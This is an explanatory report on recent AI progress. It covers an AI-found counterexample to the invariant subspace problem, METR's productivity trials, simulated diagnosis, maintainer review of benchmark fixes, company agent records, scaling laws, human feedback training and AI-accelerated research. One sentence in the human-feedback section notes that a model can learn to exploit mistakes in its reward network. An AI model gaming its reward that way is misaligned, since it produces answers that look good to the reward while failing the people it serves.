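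In infinitely many dimensions there is no such polynomial. The vectors are now infinite lists of complex numbers (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) for which |a₁|² + |a₂|² + |a₃|² + … is finite, and they form a Hilbert space. One operator shifts every list one place to the right, turning it into (0, a₁, a₂, …). No line is invariant under this shift, but the subspace of lists starting with 0 is, because every shifted list starts with 0.

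The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, which are always invariant. The operator must be bounded, meaning it never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of vectors in it approaches a limit, the limit is in it too. If the subspace didn't have to be closed, it would be easy to prove that the answer is yes.

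We can also put the question in terms of single vectors. For any nonzero vector v, the linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v, T³v and so on, together with their limits, form the smallest closed invariant subspace that contains v. For the shift, if v is (0, 1, 0, 0, …), every vector in this subspace has 0 as its first entry. If an operator had no closed invariant subspaces except {0} and the whole space, these combinations would come as close as we like to every vector in the space, whichever nonzero v we started from.

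Claude constructed such an operator, so the answer to the problem is no. Most earlier evidence on Hilbert spaces had suggested the answer was yes. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) traces the problem's history from 1954, when Aronszajn and Smith proved that compact operators, a large class, always have invariant subspaces. Lomonosov extended this to many more operators in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in a wider family of spaces, but these did not apply to Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it when a gap appeared within days. Enflo claimed another such proof in 2023.

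Claude's operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. Each is based on a nilpotent operator, which turns every vector into zero if we apply it enough times. For example, shifting a list of three numbers to the right and dropping the last turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). The construction uses such blocks in ever larger spaces. The proof that the limit has no invariant subspace is by contradiction.

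The construction builds on another AI result, OpenAI's October solution to an easier version of the problem, which used blocks separated by projections. Claude read that construction on 5 November, while working on the problem. A projection that commutes with an operator determines an invariant subspace, so OpenAI's design could not settle the full question. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and had a proof by 14 November.

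An internal research version of Claude found the proof. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on its presentation. A Lean version passed two outside checkers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild, which passed three, and confirms that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also written a step-by-step explanation of the proof.

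The paper and the Lean code differ slightly. They take the limit in different senses, and one estimate in the code has an extra factor of two. Such differences can be more serious. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the computer has checked a proof of the theorem, but not the proof given in the paper.

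### Failed attempts and work without checkable answers

A benchmark like FrontierMath has a fixed number of problems, so a score of 94% also shows how often the model failed. A list of solved open problems doesn't show how many problems the models attempted. If a company publishes 400 proofs, its models may have attempted 500 problems or 50,000, which would imply very different abilities. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants help with one particular problem.

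Companies could also have found the famous problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this suspicion was reasonable until November but does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. That is a good argument against pure luck in the choice of problem, but the success rate is still unknown. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is at least as well known and remains open.

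There is better evidence that AI is useful across mathematics. According to Quanta, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose a contribution from AI, and the true share is probably higher because some authors conceal it. But a disclosed contribution could be anything from the main idea to copyediting.

It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other work. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because no program can check each step of a wedding plan the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. METR found that none of the AI tests designed by models was useful, which also suggests that models struggle with work that is hard to check.

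Mathematics has work of this kind too, such as deciding which questions are worth asking or explaining why a theorem is true. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The 17 million lines of Lean may contain either, but Williams notes that the code is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

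## Trials and company records of AI at work

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean's kernel, which verifies every step of a proof. Researchers have instead measured how much AI helps with such work by running controlled trials that randomize when people may use it. AI companies have also begun to publish records of the tasks their own staff give to agents.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

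METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job, with equal odds. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or encouraging people to split one job into several. In METR's trial, the developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI for it, which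 largely avoids this problem. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made jobs take 19% longer on average. The developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to cut the time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

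The developers could generally tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts for individual jobs matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where the model could help least and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

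Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. In an earlier experiment they cite, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and models' training data contains many of those. METR's developers, by contrast, were experts on huge projects with strict standards. Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest.

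### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
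| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish a speed-up by itself. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because many people who gained most from AI no longer wanted to work without it, and some refused to take part. Of the participants METR (2026) surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

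Leaving a few such jobs out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and a ninth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All nine take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, a saving of half. If the developer keeps the ninth job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Developers increasingly did other things while an agent worked, so they found it hard to report how long each job had taken. Some left jobs unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of those jobs.

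*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted online, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately lean high. This gives a useful sense of scale, but nobody knows how much AI would have helped with the tasks that no one submitted.

The first trial had some of the same problems. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The coin flip still made the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, so the slowdown is good evidence about those tasks. It may not hold for all their work, even in early 2025.

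Among the ten who returned, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speed-up of similar size within about a year. The selection problems are more likely to have hidden a benefit than to have created a false one, so AI was probably helping experienced programmers by early 2026, though the size of the benefit can't be determined from this trial.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids these problems by letting everyone use AI and giving them all the same task, so nobody had a reason to stay away or could choose easier work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of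 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit over working without AI. The task also has a clear score, and models do best on that sort of task.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In medicine, a recent comparison puts AI well ahead of people working without it. Microsoft published the study in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the share of cases that each got right:

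| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases, so their low score there doesn't simply reflect gaps in memory. The format is also more demanding than a medical exam, which lists all the relevant findings, because the doctor or the system had to work out what to ask. However, the journal selects cases that are rare or confusing, so they are hard for almost anyone, and in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. The result on the emergency cases is more relevant to ordinary medicine, and there the physicians scored closer to the system, though still 33 points behind.

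A simulated patient is much easier to question than a real one because the answers come from a case file already written in clear medical language. Real patients forget when a symptom began, leave out embarrassing details, or describe chest pain as indigestion. Doctors also learn from how a patient looks and moves, and the simulation removes that advantage. Every simulated case ends in a known diagnosis, but many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system that is excellent at identifying rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients or alarm them needlessly.

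The study therefore tests one part of a doctor's job, reasoning from findings to a diagnosis. The system's lead on that part is too large for the format alone to explain. To show that patients would be better off, a trial would have to randomly assign real patients to doctors with and without the system and track their outcomes.

### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

Like trials with simulated patients, software benchmarks can leave out part of the real work. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug fixes that METR analyzed with its time-horizon method, counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to accept it.

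METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from three of the projects in the benchmark, to review 296 fixes written by AI models and 47 written by people. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The projects had accepted all 47 human fixes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This shows how much such decisions vary, so METR counts 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

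Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when the tests did. Many of the rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or did not solve the problem.

The benchmark's tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write such tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked 27 issues for this mistake and found it in only one. On these three projects, at least, the tests were much more likely to pass bad code than to fail good code.

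The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better instructions would probably fix much of the bad style. But someone has to read the first attempt and write those comments, and a benchmark score leaves out that person's time. This helps explain how models that passed the tests on 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems could slow down METR's developers in early 2025.

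Review also seems to have become a bottleneck for companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Faros sells tools for measuring such things, and its data can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the companies. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study with a similar pattern, in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

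### How OpenAI measures its agents' success

OpenAI has more direct evidence from the work its own researchers give to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each task where there is evidence of the outcome. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

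That last step could greatly distort the success rate. If the classifier finds 30 successes, 35 failures and 35 unclear results in 100 tasks, the reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 65%.

OpenAI updated the method for a second report, in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

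| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates leave out the tasks on which a researcher stepped in to help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The table does not count a six-hour task as a success if a researcher had to answer one question partway through, even though the researcher still saved most of the six hours.

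The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices probably changed as they learned what agents were good at. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. At those rates, a team that switched from 30% monitoring and 70% coding of this kind to 70% monitoring and 30% coding would see its overall success rate rise from 41% to 63% with the same model.

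The effect can also go the other way, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in the models' abilities. Still, it would take a very large change in delegation to explain a doubling within one band and almost a tripling in the other, so the models, or the tools around them, had probably improved too.

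Other figures in the report measure activity or opinion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, which measures how much researchers used them but not how good the results were. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That is a strong endorsement and more specific than a claim to be faster, but METR's developers were also confident that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor judgment about research.

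### The gap between benchmarks and company records

Google has begun to publish similar data. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document describing the model at release, includes evidence from work inside the company. Naam compared both companies' data with the results expected from benchmarks.

METR had not measured suitable time horizons for these models, so Naam estimates their horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compares these with their horizons on real work. At 80% success, the estimated benchmark horizon is 33 times the real-work horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

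Twelve minutes seems hard to believe next to a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. But the two are consistent. METR's logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of a task, can be drawn through OpenAI's two published figures for each month. With each band placed at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the results are:

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
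|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, because the October curve is quite flat. Agents often managed long tasks but also failed at many short ones.

The table also partly supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening. The horizon at 80% success hardly changed in seven months, which fits the claim, but the horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. A researcher who can easily check the result and try again benefits from the growth at 50%, while one who needs to rely on the first attempt has gained little.

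One of three replies Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert from. The conversion is uncertain, since METR's own estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, but errors in the scores could not produce a gap of this size. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year while METR's horizon doubled about every 131 days, so one doubling corresponds to roughly five and a half points. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 27 points, which is more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A gap also appears without the index. METR measured an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That is about five times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes in the autumn, when its researchers had newer models.

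The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system, or an experiment that needs data the company doesn't have. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with complete instructions and can be passed. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and a measured 80% horizon would be close to meaningless.

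One way to estimate this effect is to assume that a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible. Agents' success rates in October would then rise from 46% and 35% to 57.5% and 43.75% once those tasks are excluded. The same curve would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16, shrinking a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. One in five is a generous guess, and no public data shows the real share.

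Comparing horizons at 50% success avoids much of the problem and also gives a smaller gap. If OpenAI's 80% horizon was 12 minutes, the benchmark prediction at that level was about 6.6 hours. In METR's 2025 data, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so the benchmark prediction at 50% would be 26 to 40 hours, which is 12 to 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon on real work.

The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could weaken the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company. It does little to weaken the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with the same models' predicted performance. To explain those ratios, Anthropic's models would have to be unusually good at real work for their benchmark scores, and outsiders can't check whether they are. According to The Rundown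 AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude took the lead in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. But taking the lead means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude gave some of the ratings. METR had access to much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

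A gap of roughly tenfold therefore remains after all three replies, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Much of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. OpenAI does not specify whether its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code. If they do, a task that takes that researcher 12 minutes could take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. In that case, agents at OpenAI may perform about as well as the benchmarks predict, but a manager who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of an experienced employee's work would overestimate the agents about tenfold.

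## What drove the improvement

A past rate of progress is a guide to the future only if its causes continue. If models improved mainly because companies multiplied their spending on computing every year, progress will slow when companies can no longer afford the increases. If better methods were the main cause, models could keep improving on a fixed budget. And if AI has begun to help find those methods, progress could speed up.

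### Growth in computing power

The training compute of notable models in Epoch AI's database has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 4 million to 49 million over the 11 years from 2015 to 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's models rise even faster, because GPT-1 was small for its time.

| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) |
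|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated it from reports about the model's size and training data. Estimates for recent models are even less certain. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculates from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations. That would be about 3,000 times as many as GPT-3 took just under six years earlier. This is roughly a fourfold increase each year, which fits the longer trend.

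More compute pays for more parameters and more training text, and both make a model better at predicting text by a fairly regular amount. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average penalty per token, which equals the logarithm of the perplexity. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, "She poured the coffee into a" could be followed by "cup" or "mug". The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited training text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

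DeepMind published the wrong constants for this formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that the formula with those constants did not fit the data. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for print biased the predictions further. Margins of error as narrow as those DeepMind reported would also have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

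With these constants, we can work out what happens when a developer multiplies both parameters and data by ten, and then does it again:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 7.1 |

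The first 100-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18, so steady improvement requires compute to grow exponentially, as it did throughout the decade.

The formula also shows why developers have to increase both parameters and training tokens. With 20 billion tokens, even a model with infinitely many parameters would have a loss of 2.173, which is worse than the 10-billion-parameter model in the table. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%.

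Adding the two terms separately is a simplification. *Skaling* (2026) tests a form in which the effects of parameters and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this form's error in predicting the loss of bigger models was about a third of the original formula's, but it was hardly more accurate for the most distant predictions. The formula covers only the loss, so it can't predict which abilities a model will have.

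### Better methods at equal compute

The paper that introduced the transformer contains the clearest early evidence that methods matter. The larger transformer in the paper and Google's recurrent translation system were each trained to translate English into German with about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The transformer scored 28.4 on the BLEU scale, and the recurrent system scored 24.6. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of the compute.

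In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found one reason transformers outperformed LSTMs. With equal numbers of parameters, the two predicted the first tokens of a passage about equally well. After about 100 tokens, the LSTMs stopped gaining from further context, while the transformers kept improving. This is what one would expect if an LSTM's fixed-size summary of the passage loses earlier words.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the combined effect of all such improvements by comparing language models released between 2012 and 2023. It concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year. The paper also found that growth in compute explained more of the total improvement than better methods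 did.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, investigated which innovations had made training more efficient. By their reading of the earlier estimate, training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. The researchers attributed less than another factor of 10 to everything else they found in the literature, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

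Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute, and found that the transformer's advantage grew. For example, if an LSTM needed twice as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁷ operations, and that ratio doubled with every tenfold increase, the LSTM would need 128 times as much at 10²³ operations. Extrapolating from their actual measurements, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

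Some of the best methods help mainly in large models, so someone with a single graphics card in 2015 would have gained much less from a transformer than OpenAI did with GPT-3. For the same reason, we can't divide the decade's progress neatly between compute and methods. If compute stopped growing, methods would probably seem to improve more slowly too.

Small models have become much faster to train in recent years. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, people race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by late 2025. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, treats the contest as a record of inventions. Muon, a new way of adjusting parameters, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. But the contest rewards speed, so part of the gain comes from using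 the chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the number of operations.

### Training on human feedback

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes it useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much OpenAI could improve GPT-3 after pretraining. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, are closely related to the 2021 model that wrote a limerick about a dog named Rex.

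About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, a separate network learned to give each answer a reward r, such that

chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning then made high-reward answers more likely. It also penalized the model for drifting far from its earlier probabilities, because the reward network makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

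The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI gave the full-sized GPT-3 the same training, the contractors preferred its answers to the original's 85% of the time. This extra training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used for pretraining.

The small InstructGPT model can't have learned more about the world from human feedback than GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of tokens. Contractors preferred its answers because they were judging whether answers did what the prompt asked, and GPT-3 often ignored the request. When OpenAI added worked examples to GPT-3's prompts, the share of comparisons won by the full-sized InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. Human feedback therefore partly replaced careful prompting, but it also brought improvements that prompting could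 not. Once a model reliably follows instructions, more training of this kind won't produce another jump like the one from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

### Longer thinking

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model when its final answer passes a check, rather than relying on people's preferences, as in DeepSeek's training on mathematics problems. This makes each step more reliable and teaches the model to use longer reasoning well, by trying another approach or checking a result.

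OpenAI's results for o1 separate some of these effects. On a difficult American school math competition from 2024, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when another program picked from 1,000 attempts. The last two gains came from using more computation on each problem, with no further training of o1.

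Going from one attempt to 64 multiplied the cost by 64 but removed only about a third of the errors. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how the best results from reasoning models keep improving as people spend more on running them, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly.

Scaling up reinforcement learning also added unusually little to total training compute at first. When it takes 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the growth of models' time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is sound, but there was no clear sign of a slowdown by late 2026. The argument leaves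 out pretraining, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures suggest had also begun to improve faster.

### The falling price of a given score

Better methods and chips also make existing abilities cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the hardest GPQA questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

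How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how new the achievement is. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games. When models first reach a score, the price of achieving it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls at 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress.

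Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) bases the 13-fold estimate on data since 2023, and rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a harder one. Its own estimate is 5- to 10-fold. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall in price to better methods. That is close to the 2.8-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found in training, although running a model and training one are different tasks.

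A benchmark price leaves out much of what a business pays for, such as failed attempts and the time of the person who checks the work. If an agent's attempt costs $10 and an hour of checking costs $100, cutting the price of the attempt to $1 lowers the total by only 8%. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices.

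Lower prices lead to further progress, because training a reasoning model requires generating enormous numbers of attempts at problems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same spending on chips therefore buys many more training attempts and many more agents working on AI research.

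### AI's contribution to AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether such agents have sped up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

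METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

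Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

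Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the same pace before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. The forum post that estimated Mythos Preview's compute suggested that the jump might be temporary if the model was larger than the trend predicted. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

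METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. This is the most important number in the assessment and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

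If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast.

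Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

speed of finding methods = √(work × experiments).

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the speed requires nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly ten times, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

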